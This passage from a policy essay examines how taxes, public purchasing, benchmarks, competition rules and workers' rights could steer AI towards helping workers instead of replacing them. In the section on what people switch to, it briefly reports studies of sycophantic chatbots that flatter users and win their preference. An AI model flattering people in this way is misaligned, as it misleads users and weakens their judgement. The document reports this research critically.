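Some people argue that developers will have to replace workers, whatever they intend, because only wages are large enough to repay the spending on data centres. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports 2026 investment plans from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total up to $740 billion. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

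Suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. Repaying $740 billion then takes about $195 billion a year. If half of all revenue goes on electricity, staff and research, customers have to pay $390 billion a year, nearly four times what the two developers were earning. If companies kept investing at this rate for five years, customers would have to pay about $1.95 trillion a year. That is around an eighth of the roughly $15 trillion US employers spend each year on pay and benefits, although the customers would be all over the world.

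The table shows the number of workers whose employers would have to buy AI to cover the whole $1.95 trillion, assuming each worker costs $80,000 a year and employers pay the AI's seller a quarter of any productivity gain.

| What the AI does | What the employer pays each year | Workers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a worker 10 per cent more productive | $2,000 | 975 million |
| Makes a worker 50 per cent more productive | $10,000 | 195 million |
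| Replaces a worker, for half the cost | $40,000 | 49 million |
| Replaces a worker, for a sixth of the cost | $13,300 | About 146 million |

The argument is right that modest tools couldn't repay spending on this scale, because small gains in productivity would have to come from nearly a billion workers earning $80,000, and far fewer exist. But a tool that made people 50% more productive would bring in almost as much per worker as a replacement sold at a competitive price. The calculation also assumes that AI at work must repay all the spending, when these four companies use data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing too.

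Money a company has already spent doesn't change which product is most profitable to sell. A data centre's owner will rent computing power to the makers of Coach or Resolver, whichever pays more. Developers face pressure to replace workers when they need to raise money again, because a share of all wages is a more exciting promise to investors than a monthly fee for a helpful assistant. Employers have no obligation to fulfil that promise. If AI earns too little, investors lose money and the spare computing power becomes cheap for anyone, including people building tools for workers.

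## Taxes, public purchasing and research funding

Investors fund what employers will buy, and employers buy what raises their profits, so a government that wants different AI has to change what is profitable. It can do this by setting rules, taxing some products, buying others or paying for research. Acemoglu and colleagues, who believe the market produces too little pro-worker AI, suggest nine directions for policy.

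| Direction | What a government would do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use its spending on both to get AI that supports nurses, doctors and teachers |
| Expertise in government | Hire AI specialists to advise its agencies |
| Research grants | Pay for research on how AI can support people's decisions and learning |
| Prizes | Have companies compete for public money, and reward what works |
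| Tax code | Tax hiring and training people no more heavily than buying equipment or software |
| Competition | Examine mergers more strictly and stop predatory pricing |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say in how employers use AI |
| Intellectual property | Give people more control over the expertise that AI learns from them |
| Occupational licences | Let people with AI tools do work that licences now reserve for others |

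They don't estimate how much any of these would change what developers build. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from Brookings, which also published the nine directions, sorts policies by their purpose. Brakes slow automation. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers. Steers influence the choices of employers and workers. Several bills in New York, for example, would tax companies that replace people or deny those companies subsidies. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, soften the harm. Shifts change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth, for example through a shorter working week or a public fund that holds shares in AI companies.

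Most of the nine directions are steers. A tax on AI can belong to any of the four groups, depending on its size and how the government uses the revenue. For example, a tax is a buffer if it is too small to change what employers buy and the money goes to unemployed people.

### How the United States taxes people and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that taxes take between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of what US employers pay for labour. The effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this fall came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of their purchases sooner.

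Congress has since made these rules more generous with a 2025 law that permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the rates for corporations before and after that law. Each rate is the share of an investment's pre-tax return that goes to tax over the investment's lifetime. If a machine must earn 5.17 per cent before tax to give investors the 5 per cent they need after tax, the rate is 0.17/5.17, or 3.3 per cent.

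| What a corporation spends on | Rate before the 2025 law | Rate under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Training in skills specific to the company | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

The negative rates in the table are subsidies, and a developer can get them for research on replacing workers as well as on helping them. Companies can deduct training as quickly as software, so the tax disadvantage of employing people comes from the taxes on their pay. This complicates the usual complaint that the tax code favors machines over training.

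A gap of this size can make the less productive choice cheaper. Suppose a clerk will work for $20 an hour after tax. Software can do the same job for $27 an hour, of which $25 pays for making and running it and $2 is the after-tax return its investors need.

| Taxes | Cost of the clerk | Cost of the software | The employer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $27.00 | The clerk |
| 30% on pay, 1.8% on the return | $28.57 | $27.04 | The software |
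| 30% on both | $28.57 | $27.86 | The software |
| 30% on pay, 1.8% on the return, and a 10.15% tax on automation | $28.57 | $29.78 | The clerk |
| 18.22% on pay, 26.65% on the return | $24.46 | $27.73 | The clerk |

In the second row, the employer saves $1.53 an hour by using software that costs the economy $7 more than the clerk's time. Equal tax rates don't change the decision, because the tax applies only to the $2 return. Software goes out of date within a few years, so most of its cost is the purchase price. Raising the tax on software to match the tax on labour would therefore do less than the gap between the rates suggests.

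The last row shows the rates that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider best. They want a lower rate on labour because rents and other frictions keep employment too low even before taxes. They calculate that moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4 per cent. The overall benefit would equal only 0.38 per cent of consumption, because people who take the extra jobs give up free time. If the government left other taxes alone, the best tax on automation would be 10.15 per cent, which would raise employment by 1.14 per cent.

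These gains depend on whether the people replaced by software find other work. If the clerk stops working, the economy has spent $27 an hour on software to give them free time they valued at $20. If the clerk moves to another job where an employer pays $28.57 an hour for equally valuable work, the economy gains $28.57 of output for $27 of software. The tax gap causes excessive automation only to the extent that people work less.

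### When tax breaks for machines create jobs

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) examines the effects of bonus depreciation, a tax break that made equipment cheaper for US companies from 2001 by letting them deduct its cost sooner. At the 35 per cent corporate tax rate of the time, deducting a $100 machine saved a company $35, and the saving was worth more if it came at once. The plants that gained most used equipment they would otherwise have had to deduct slowly.

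The economists compared the third of manufacturing plants that gained most with the other two-thirds. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2001. By 2011 the top third had 7.8 per cent more capital and 9.5 per cent more employees than if they had kept pace with the rest. Their average pay fell by 2.7 per cent, but only because they hired more young and less educated people, who earn less.

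When machines become cheaper, a plant may use them in place of people, but its costs also fall, so it can sell more and needs more of everything, including workers. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this growth alone would have raised employment by 10 per cent. The number of production workers rose slightly more, by 11.5 per cent, so machines seem to have made these workers more useful. Employment of other staff rose less, by 8.1 per cent, which suggests that the plants used machines to replace a little of their work. This group includes office workers, whose tasks are closer to those AI can do.

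The plants may have taken some of their sales, and therefore jobs, from competitors. This is less likely to explain the whole effect because Curtis and colleagues found similar effects in data on whole industries within each state. But comparing two groups can't measure jobs lost equally in both. The tax break also covered every kind of equipment, from conveyor belts to robots, in the years before modern AI. Still, employment rose more in industries that were more likely to adopt robots, the opposite of what someone worried about automation would predict.

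The study is good evidence against raising taxes on all equipment to protect jobs. It is weaker evidence against a tax on automation, because Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo distinguish between giving machines new tasks and improving machines that do tasks already automated. If a government couldn't adopt the best rates, they recommend that it cut the tax on capital from 10 to 8.39 per cent and add a 12.9 per cent tax on automation. They calculate that this combination would raise employment by 1.59 per cent, more than the automation tax alone. But the tax office would need to know which machines took over tasks from people.

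### Why most economists want a robot tax to be small or temporary

Economists usually advise governments not to tax the things businesses use to produce goods. If a tax on ovens leads bakers to bake in a costlier way, there is less bread for everyone. A tax on what people buy can raise the same money without changing how bakers work. In the model in *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a government that taxes the ordinary return on capital could always make some people better off, and no one worse off, by taxing consumption instead. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things.

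Taxing robots can still make sense if the government has no better way to help the people they replace. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation. A tax on robots supports these workers' pay without the government having to identify each of them. Once they have retired, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning put the best tax on robots at 1 to 3.7 per cent and find that it may fall as automation spreads. The tax on automation that Beraja and Zorzi propose is also small and temporary.

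Taxes this small affect the decision to automate only where a machine costs nearly as much as a person. In the clerk example, a 3.7 per cent tax would add $1 an hour to the cost of the software, which would still be cheaper than the clerk. If AI handles a $20 insurance claim for $2, even a 10 per cent tax adds only 20 cents. This limits the usefulness of small taxes less than it might, because the strongest case for slowing automation concerns machines that save hardly anything. Keeping people in jobs that AI does far more cheaply would require a much higher tax, like the one in *The AI Layoff Trap*, and a good reason to give up the savings.

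South Korea has come closest to such a policy. In 2017 its government moved to cut a tax credit for companies that invested in automation equipment by up to two percentage points. This only reduced an existing subsidy, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. The advantage of reducing a subsidy is that the government has already decided which machines qualify, so it doesn't need a new definition of a robot.

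### Finding something to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that US governments have proposed, adopted or could adopt, without recommending any. The taxes have several purposes, including raising revenue and making data centres pay the costs they impose on their neighbours. The last column of the table applies them to the imaginary products Coach, which helps a furniture shop's support staff, and Resolver, which answers half of the customers by itself.

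| Tax on | Who pays | Example | Effect on the choice between Coach and Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Their operators, owners and investors, and cloud providers | Electricity tax | Falls on whichever uses more computing |
| Chips | Data-centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Tariff on AI chips | Falls on whichever uses more computing |
| Data | Makers of AI models, platforms and data brokers | Tax on surveillance data | Little direct effect |
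| AI companies and products | AI companies and the businesses that use them | Token tax | Falls on whichever writes more |
| Automation | Employers | Robot tax | Falls on Resolver alone, if the tax office can tell them apart |

A token tax could fall more heavily on a product that helps staff than on one that replaces them. Coach suggests a reply to each of the shop's 10,000 monthly queries, while Resolver, which replaces staff, answers 5,000. If every reply is the same length, Coach's maker pays twice as much tax. A developer could also reduce its tax bill by changing its software to divide text into fewer, longer tokens.

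Other units have similar problems. Leahey (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Tax column on a Senate bill that taxes "computational processing" and defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data. If that meant the data an AI produces, a letter rejecting an insurance claim could fit into one unit, while a minute of telephone-quality speech, about 480 kilobytes, would be 48 units. The tax on the voice tool that helps deaf couriers would be far higher than the tax on software that replaces a claims clerk.

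Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September 2026. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Kelly, 2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies would pay new taxes on AI and digital advertising, which would fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. In August, three House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, had introduced a bill to counter mass unemployment from AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the bill's tax on AI tokens would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

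Both bills are better designed to raise money than to change which AI systems employers buy. They are mostly buffers, in Brookings' terms, though Casar's would also create public jobs. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) attributes such plans to some progressives ahead of the midterm elections. In June, Brookings considered Washington mostly at an impasse over AI and jobs.

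If Kelly's advertising tax applied to chatbots, it could also affect consumers by making ads less profitable compared with subscriptions. This would help them in the model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, where ads mislead naive users. But users in the Facebook experiment minded ads much less than fees, which suggests that a shift to subscriptions could hurt them.

ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) objects to taxes on companies' use of AI, including taxes on tokens, computing or automation, because they raise the cost of becoming more productive. This is a fair objection to a token tax, which would apply equally to a tool that finds tumours and one that saves a few cents on a phone call. ITIF also doubts that governments need the money. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 per cent to about 21 per cent over a decade for tax revenue to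 keep weakening.

Korinek and Lockwood's model shows how serious that extreme case would be. If labour receives a share L of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise, the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of output, is:

L/(1 + εL)

With ε at 0.5, the limit is about 44 per cent of output when labour's share is 57 per cent, and 19 per cent when it is 21 per cent. All US taxes together now raise about 25 per cent of output. Even reaching 19 per cent would require a tax of about 90 per cent on pay. If labour's share fell that low, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, and also on taxing profits from things that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Neither tax would steer AI towards helping workers, but that would matter less because there would be much less work for people to do.

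### Governments as customers

A government buying AI can specify the product it wants, without having to define the bad products that a tax would cover. US governments are already large buyers in two sectors where Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to support skilled people. Health care accounts for about 18 per cent of the US economy, and public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of its $4.9 trillion cost in 2023. Education accounts for about 6 per cent, and governments provide 92 per cent of spending on schools and 39 per cent of spending on colleges and universities.

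Governments can use this money to buy AI directly or to change what they pay doctors and hospitals for. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. If a programme pays $100 for a visit to a nurse who uses an AI assistant and nothing for a diagnosis by AI alone, clinics will want the assistant, even if the AI alone costs only $5. Developers will then build AI assistants for nurses, because clinics can charge for visits that use them.

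Patients and taxpayers might still prefer the $5 diagnosis if it were as good. A payment rule that keeps a nurse in the room protects the nurse's job as well as the patient, and it takes evidence to distinguish the two effects. Payment rules can also unintentionally reward replacing staff. A hospital that receives a fixed sum for each operation keeps whatever it saves on staff, so it has the same incentive to replace them as any other employer. A new payment can't help if a state's licensing rules forbid the nurse to do the work. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more.

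The United States has used public money to spread technology in hospitals. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the HITECH Act of 2009, which paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and later penalised those that didn't. Adoption rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all hospitals in less than a decade. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) provide better evidence that the law caused much of this rise. The yearly increase in the share of hospitals with electronic records went from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among those eligible for the payments, and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among those that were ineligible. The yearly increase therefore grew by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals.

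The law was less successful at giving doctors a tool that helped them. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 US physicians and found that for every hour with patients, they spent nearly two on records and other desk work. Some of that paperwork existed before computers, so the law isn't responsible for all of it. But the software's customers were hospitals rather than the doctors who typed in the data, and hospitals needed software that would satisfy the government and the insurers that paid them.

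The choice of what to measure therefore matters more than the size of the budget. Suppose a school district had to choose between the two AI tutors in the Turkish experiment. Judging by practice scores alone, it would buy either one. But if it required an exam without AI, it would reject the plain chatbot and question whether to pay for GPT Tutor, since students with a textbook did as well. A large district could require such a trial before buying, which few individual parents could do.

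This requires people in government who understand AI well enough to write the condition and judge the result. Acemoglu and colleagues say that governments currently lack this capacity, and want a federal group of AI specialists to advise other agencies. Brookings makes a similar complaint about US training programmes, which it says cost little by international standards and still give a poor return.

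### Grants, prizes and public models

Governments can also pay for research that companies neglect. Acemoglu and colleagues want grants for research on how AI can support people's judgement and learning without weakening either. They think the US government's spending on AI research, close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, is enough to make a difference. That amount is about 0.4 per cent of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Industry hired nearly 70 per cent of new US doctoral graduates in AI in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

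Researchers with grants of this size can't compete with developers to build the most capable models, but research on design, such as GPT Tutor or Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, costs much less. Neither project could give a company a reason to sell the result.

A prize gives companies part of that reason, because the government pays whoever meets the goal. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer prizes to buying a product that officials specify in advance, with DARPA, the US military's research agency, as their model. Companies try different approaches, and most fail. China tolerates many failures among the firms it subsidises, but the economists aren't sure that American politics would allow this. The government also has to define a prize's goal precisely, and companies will aim for exactly that goal. For example, a prize for the highest practice scores would have gone to GPT Tutor.

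Some governments go further and pay for whole AI models. In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. Anyone can inspect, change and use it. A start-up could build Coach on such a model without depending on a developer that sells a competing product. But companies can already download capable models for free, so a lack of models is probably not what keeps Coach off the market. Public models are easier to justify where people need to see how an AI was trained, or where a government doesn't want its schools and courts to depend on a few foreign companies. Public models do little to change what an employer wants from AI, since the shop could also build Resolver on Apertus.

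### Scoring people and AI together

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. It also acts as an incentive. Developers can run the test after every change to a model and keep the changes that raise the score. A high score attracts customers and investors and helps researchers publish their work, but improvements that the test doesn't measure bring none of these benefits.

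Most benchmarks test an AI by itself, often against a person. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that this steers developers towards replacing people. They cite research in which a person and an AI could do worse as a team when the AI became more accurate, because the person couldn't predict when it would be wrong. (Two of the paper's authors, Kulveit and Douglas, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.)

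Suppose one version of a coding assistant solves 80 per cent of problems alone and 82 per cent with a programmer. Another version, which stops to ask questions and flags when it is unsure, solves only 76 per cent alone but 90 per cent with the programmer. A developer that follows an ordinary benchmark, which tests the assistant alone, will release the first version, even if all its customers employ programmers.

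Kulveit and colleagues would keep the fast, cheap tests of AI alone and add tests of people working with AI. These would measure how well the team does, how smoothly the person and the AI work together, and what happens to the person, including how much they learn and how much in control they feel. Their first benchmark would use real bugs in open-source software. Some programmers would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and some with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. An AI would also try to fix the same bugs by itself. The researchers would count the bugs each group fixed and check whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. The programmers would also solve other problems without AI before and after the session.

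That last measure is the most valuable, because it would let a developer see a loss of skill before releasing a product. Shen and Tamkin found such a loss with a quiz, but no developer has to report such losses. A team score alone could reward an assistant that makes people dependent, since a person who has forgotten how to program may still do well with the AI.

Tests with people are expensive, but the cost is manageable. If 100 programmers joined each of the three groups that include people, and each worked for two hours at $75 an hour, a test would cost $45,000. Fifty such tests a year would cost $2.25 million, less than a thousandth of what the US government spent annually on AI research. However, results vary with who takes part, and groups of 100 would reveal only fairly large differences between models. The tests would also be far too slow for everyday use by a developer that runs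 an automatic test hundreds of times a day.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI models that imitate people for quicker tests, and real participants before a product's release. They accept that these models don't get tired or make all the mistakes people make. In tests by Ellis and colleagues, an AI playing the programmer was also little help in explaining why real people would like the assistant.

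They also mention LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots based on people's votes, as proof that large numbers of people can take part. It does show that, but the votes measure which answers people prefer, and chatbots can win votes by flattering the voters. A benchmark that includes people needs to measure what they can do as well as what they like.

Employers could also use the results to replace people. If the AI alone fixed 90 faults and the programmer and AI together fixed 91, the employer would see that the programmer adds almost nothing. Publishing such scores gives developers a reason to improve collaboration only if customers would pay for the improvement. The benchmark therefore works best when a buyer, such as a school system or a public insurer, makes the team's score a condition of the contract.

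## Competition rules, workers' rights and duties on AI products

Taxes and public contracts change how much a company can earn from an AI product. Governments can also change who chooses the product, by helping customers leave or by giving workers a say. They can also ban some practices, however profitable they are.

### Opening phones to rival assistants

Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter antitrust enforcement, partly because they think dominant companies profit mainly from automation and from advertising that uses people's data. Those companies also influence what start-ups build. If regulators blocked more acquisitions, some start-ups would have to find customers of their own. But an employer that wants to cut its wage bill will buy software to replace staff as readily from a start-up as from Google, and competition will make that software cheaper. Antitrust can do more for consumers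 than for workers, because consumers choose their own chatbots.

Court cases also take years. The economist Fiona Scott Morton, who modelled with Athey how an AI monopoly affects displaced workers, points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) that US and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google over its search engine, largely without success. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant. Scott Morton would prefer to prevent a monopoly in AI assistants from forming.

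Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone can't compete for them. When Scott Morton wrote, holding down the home button on an Android phone opened Google's own tools and gave those tools access to what was on the screen. Only one assistant at a time could search the data in a person's apps, and only Gemini could use the built-in channels for acting inside those apps. A rival without access to the user's calendar may lose to Gemini even if its advice is better.

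The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rivals the same access to Android as its own services, free of charge (interoperability). In July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision on what this means for AI. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Android users, who make up about 60 per cent of EU smartphone users, will be able to call a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat. They will start to benefit in July 2027. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with rival search engines, which can include chatbots that search the web.

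The main objection is security, because an assistant that can read messages and spend money can do a lot of damage. The Commission partly accepted this objection. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that five of the features now depend on a certification scheme run by Google, which returns some of the discretion that the April draft had taken away. Google has an obvious reason to be strict, since it is deciding whether its own competitors are safe enough.

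The decision doesn't cover Apple's phones, and the Act has no separate category for chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission declined to add generative AI to the list of services the Act regulates. The list already includes "virtual assistants", and *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology companies were giving the Commission their assistants' user numbers. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that a chatbot may count as a virtual assistant only if it gives people access to other services. ChatGPT fits that description better as it books and buys more things for people.

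### Taking a chat history along

People may also stay with a chatbot because it has stored information about them. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right to download their data and, where technically feasible, to have one company send it directly to another. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that builds data-transfer tools, reports in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that users can export their data from ChatGPT and Claude, but direct transfers remain rare. Claude can also import and export its "memory", the notes an assistant keeps about its user.

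Switching chatbots is easy for someone with a single question, but harder for someone whose assistant has a year of notes on their job, health and family. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, says switching takes negligible effort because anyone can open another browser tab. If that were true of all chatbot use, these measures would probably matter little.

Suppose explaining all this to a new assistant would take $90 worth of a person's time, and they expect to use the new assistant for 12 months. They will switch only if it is worth over $7.50 a month more to them than the old one, so the old seller can let its product become that much worse before losing them. If they can transfer their notes and the cost falls to $12, the seller loses them once the difference exceeds $1 a month.

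AI agents may weaken the right to move data just as it becomes more valuable. In *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative describes an agent as a model plus everything around it, including its memory, files, tools and permissions. A chat history is a list of messages that another company can read. It is much less clear where an agent stores information about its user, or whether a competitor's agent could use it. Moving this information is also risky, because a user who transfers years of private conversations to a careless company can't take them back.

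In the United States, Utah has a portability law for social media. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would require chatbot companies to provide users' conversations in a format that other software can read. Representative Valerie Foushee introduced the bill in July, and it has not become law.

### What people switch to

If people can leave easily, companies have to offer what attracts them, and that may not be good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the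 most useful advice.

There may be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, which offered 63 per cent more arguments for the choice they already leaned towards than against it. Others talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic. Those participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and seemed slightly less willing to use it again. The economists also sent their participants' typical opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

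Competition may therefore lead to a moderate level of flattery, which might do less harm than one would expect. People who used the ordinary chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer to those who had leaned the other way than people with no chatbot did, apparently because it still told them things they hadn't considered. But people have less pride at stake in an investment than in a quarrel with their partner. In such quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to make amends than criticism did.

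Portability still seems worth having, since people who discover that their chatbot misleads them need to be able to switch to another. It would do more good if people could also see how well each product's users perform without it, as in the tests Kulveit and colleagues propose.

### German works councils

Employees can't switch to another AI when their employer has chosen one. In Germany, staff in a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to bargain with management, although most small workplaces have none. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor people's behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

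This gives staff real power over an app that counts their idle minutes, but much less over software that replaces them. A council can usually make a larger employer negotiate compensation for layoffs, but can't forbid the layoffs. Its power over monitoring is also limited. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a company could allow employees to use ChatGPT without its council's consent, because they used private accounts that the company couldn't access.

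*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) found that German plants with such councils were no slower to adopt industrial robots than plants without them. The plants with councils also chose better robots, trained more people and had faster productivity growth afterwards. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2025), a foundation close to the trade unions, reports that the share of staff in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils, and that the gap temporarily grew to 14.5 points when plants introduced robots.

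Workers kept their jobs more often at firms with a works council, and older workers benefited most. *Technologisation*, published by the research institute ZEW, reports that robots cut the pay of manual workers in easily automated occupations by about 3.5 per cent, and that works councils prevented this. The councils' effects were smaller when workers were scarce, because employers then had their own reasons to keep people.

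Plants with councils may be better run in other ways, so the councils may not explain all of the difference. Installing robots in a factory is a visible, expensive project that a council can negotiate over, whereas an AI model can improve overnight in software that the staff already use.

### Workers on the board

Board seats give workers a say in what the company buys. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tests the effect of these seats using a change in German law. Germany required certain companies to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, then abolished the rule for stock corporations founded after August 1994 and kept it for older ones. The paper compares companies founded just before and just after that date, which should otherwise be much alike.

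Companies with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 per cent larger than companies without them, and pay was no different. Worker directors would be expected to reduce investment if investors feared that, once they had paid for machines, workers on the board would demand the profits as higher pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) also found less outsourcing and a moderate shift towards skilled labour. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, they reported no sign of lower revenue or employment.

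So worker directors didn't stop companies from buying machines or win workers a larger share of the proceeds. They held a third of the seats, and the other directors could always outvote them. This should ease the worry that giving workers a voice will scare off investment, but it gives little support to the hope that a few board seats will make AI serve workers.

US workers have no general legal right to either arrangement. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and labour law limits employers' ability to set up staff committees that bargain in a union's place.

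### The Hollywood writers

The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, won terms on AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Studios may not treat AI's output as a writer's work, so they can't use an AI draft to take away a writer's credit. They must also tell writers when material they give them comes from AI, and can't make them use AI (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The union also kept the right to challenge the use of writers' scripts to train AI, as the law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted.

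These terms leave writers in control of the tool and remove one of the studio's reasons for replacing them, but don't stop the studio from making fewer shows.

The next agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps the 2023 protections and also requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the studio doesn't have to pay. That is a small gain for four years in which AI will probably change a lot. The union had other priorities, above all its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs.

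### People without a vote

Works councils and unions represent people who already have jobs, and protecting those jobs may leave fewer openings for newcomers. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks needs only 70 once it has AI, and a tenth of its clerks leave each year. If it can dismiss people, it lays off 30 at once and then hires seven newcomers a year to replace those who leave. If its council prevents dismissals, it hires nobody for more than three years, until departures bring the number down to 70. The council has then protected 30 clerks, but more than 20 openings have been lost to people who had no say.

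Employers already seem to be responding to AI by cutting hiring before they cut staff, and protection for current employees would push them further in that direction. The German studies provide little evidence on this effect. Jäger and colleagues found no fall in total employment, but Findeisen and colleagues mainly followed people who already worked at the plant when it introduced robots. They also found that works councils limited the gains of staff outside production, so some of the manual workers' protection may have come at the expense of those staff.

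The writers' agreement has examples of both tendencies. From July 2027 a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health cover, up from $46,759 in 2025, which will be hardest on those with little work. But the agreement also requires studios to employ two writers during production, besides the one in charge, on more series than before. A works council could ask for something similar, such as a fixed number of trainees for every AI system the employer introduces. Training places cost current staff less than pay does, so a council might well accept them.

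### Paying the people AI learns from

Acemoglu and colleagues call it "expertise theft" when companies build AI from people's work and then use it to compete with those people. They want a legal framework in which workers own their capabilities and creative output, but they don't set out how it would work.

A payment could make both sides better off when an employer needs its staff's cooperation. In the earlier example, training an AI twin would have cut the analyst's surplus from $10 to $6 a report, so the analyst refused. It would also have cut the employer's average bonus payment from $20 to $12. A royalty of $5 a report would leave the analyst $1 better off than without the twin, and would still save the employer $3 and give it better reports. But the analyst needs a right to the royalty that lasts after training ends, because otherwise the employer can stop paying as soon as the twin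 is good enough.

US law gives most employees no such right. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work, and copyright doesn't protect know-how. Performers have more protection in California. Since 2025, a contract clause there that lets a company use a digital copy of an actor in place of the actor's own work can be void if it is too vague and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over the pirated copies.

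A general royalty would pay each person very little, because modern AI learns from so many people. If developers earned $100 billion a year and divided a tenth of it among a billion people, each would get $10. The largest developers could also afford such payments more easily than start-ups could. Payment makes more sense where a few identifiable people train a system for one employer. A union or works council could then negotiate the payment before their work is recorded.

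### Letting more people do licensed work

Licensing laws already protect some workers' expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen them so that nurses, paralegals and junior craft workers can use AI to do work the law now reserves for others. They cite research in which licensing generally raised prices and had at best mixed effects on quality. About half of US states already let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision.

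Doctors object that training matters, and they have some evidence. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found that nurse practitioners in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals used more resources than doctors and got worse results. The study predates modern AI, and a good diagnostic assistant might close the gap. A state could require a trial showing that it does before changing the rules.

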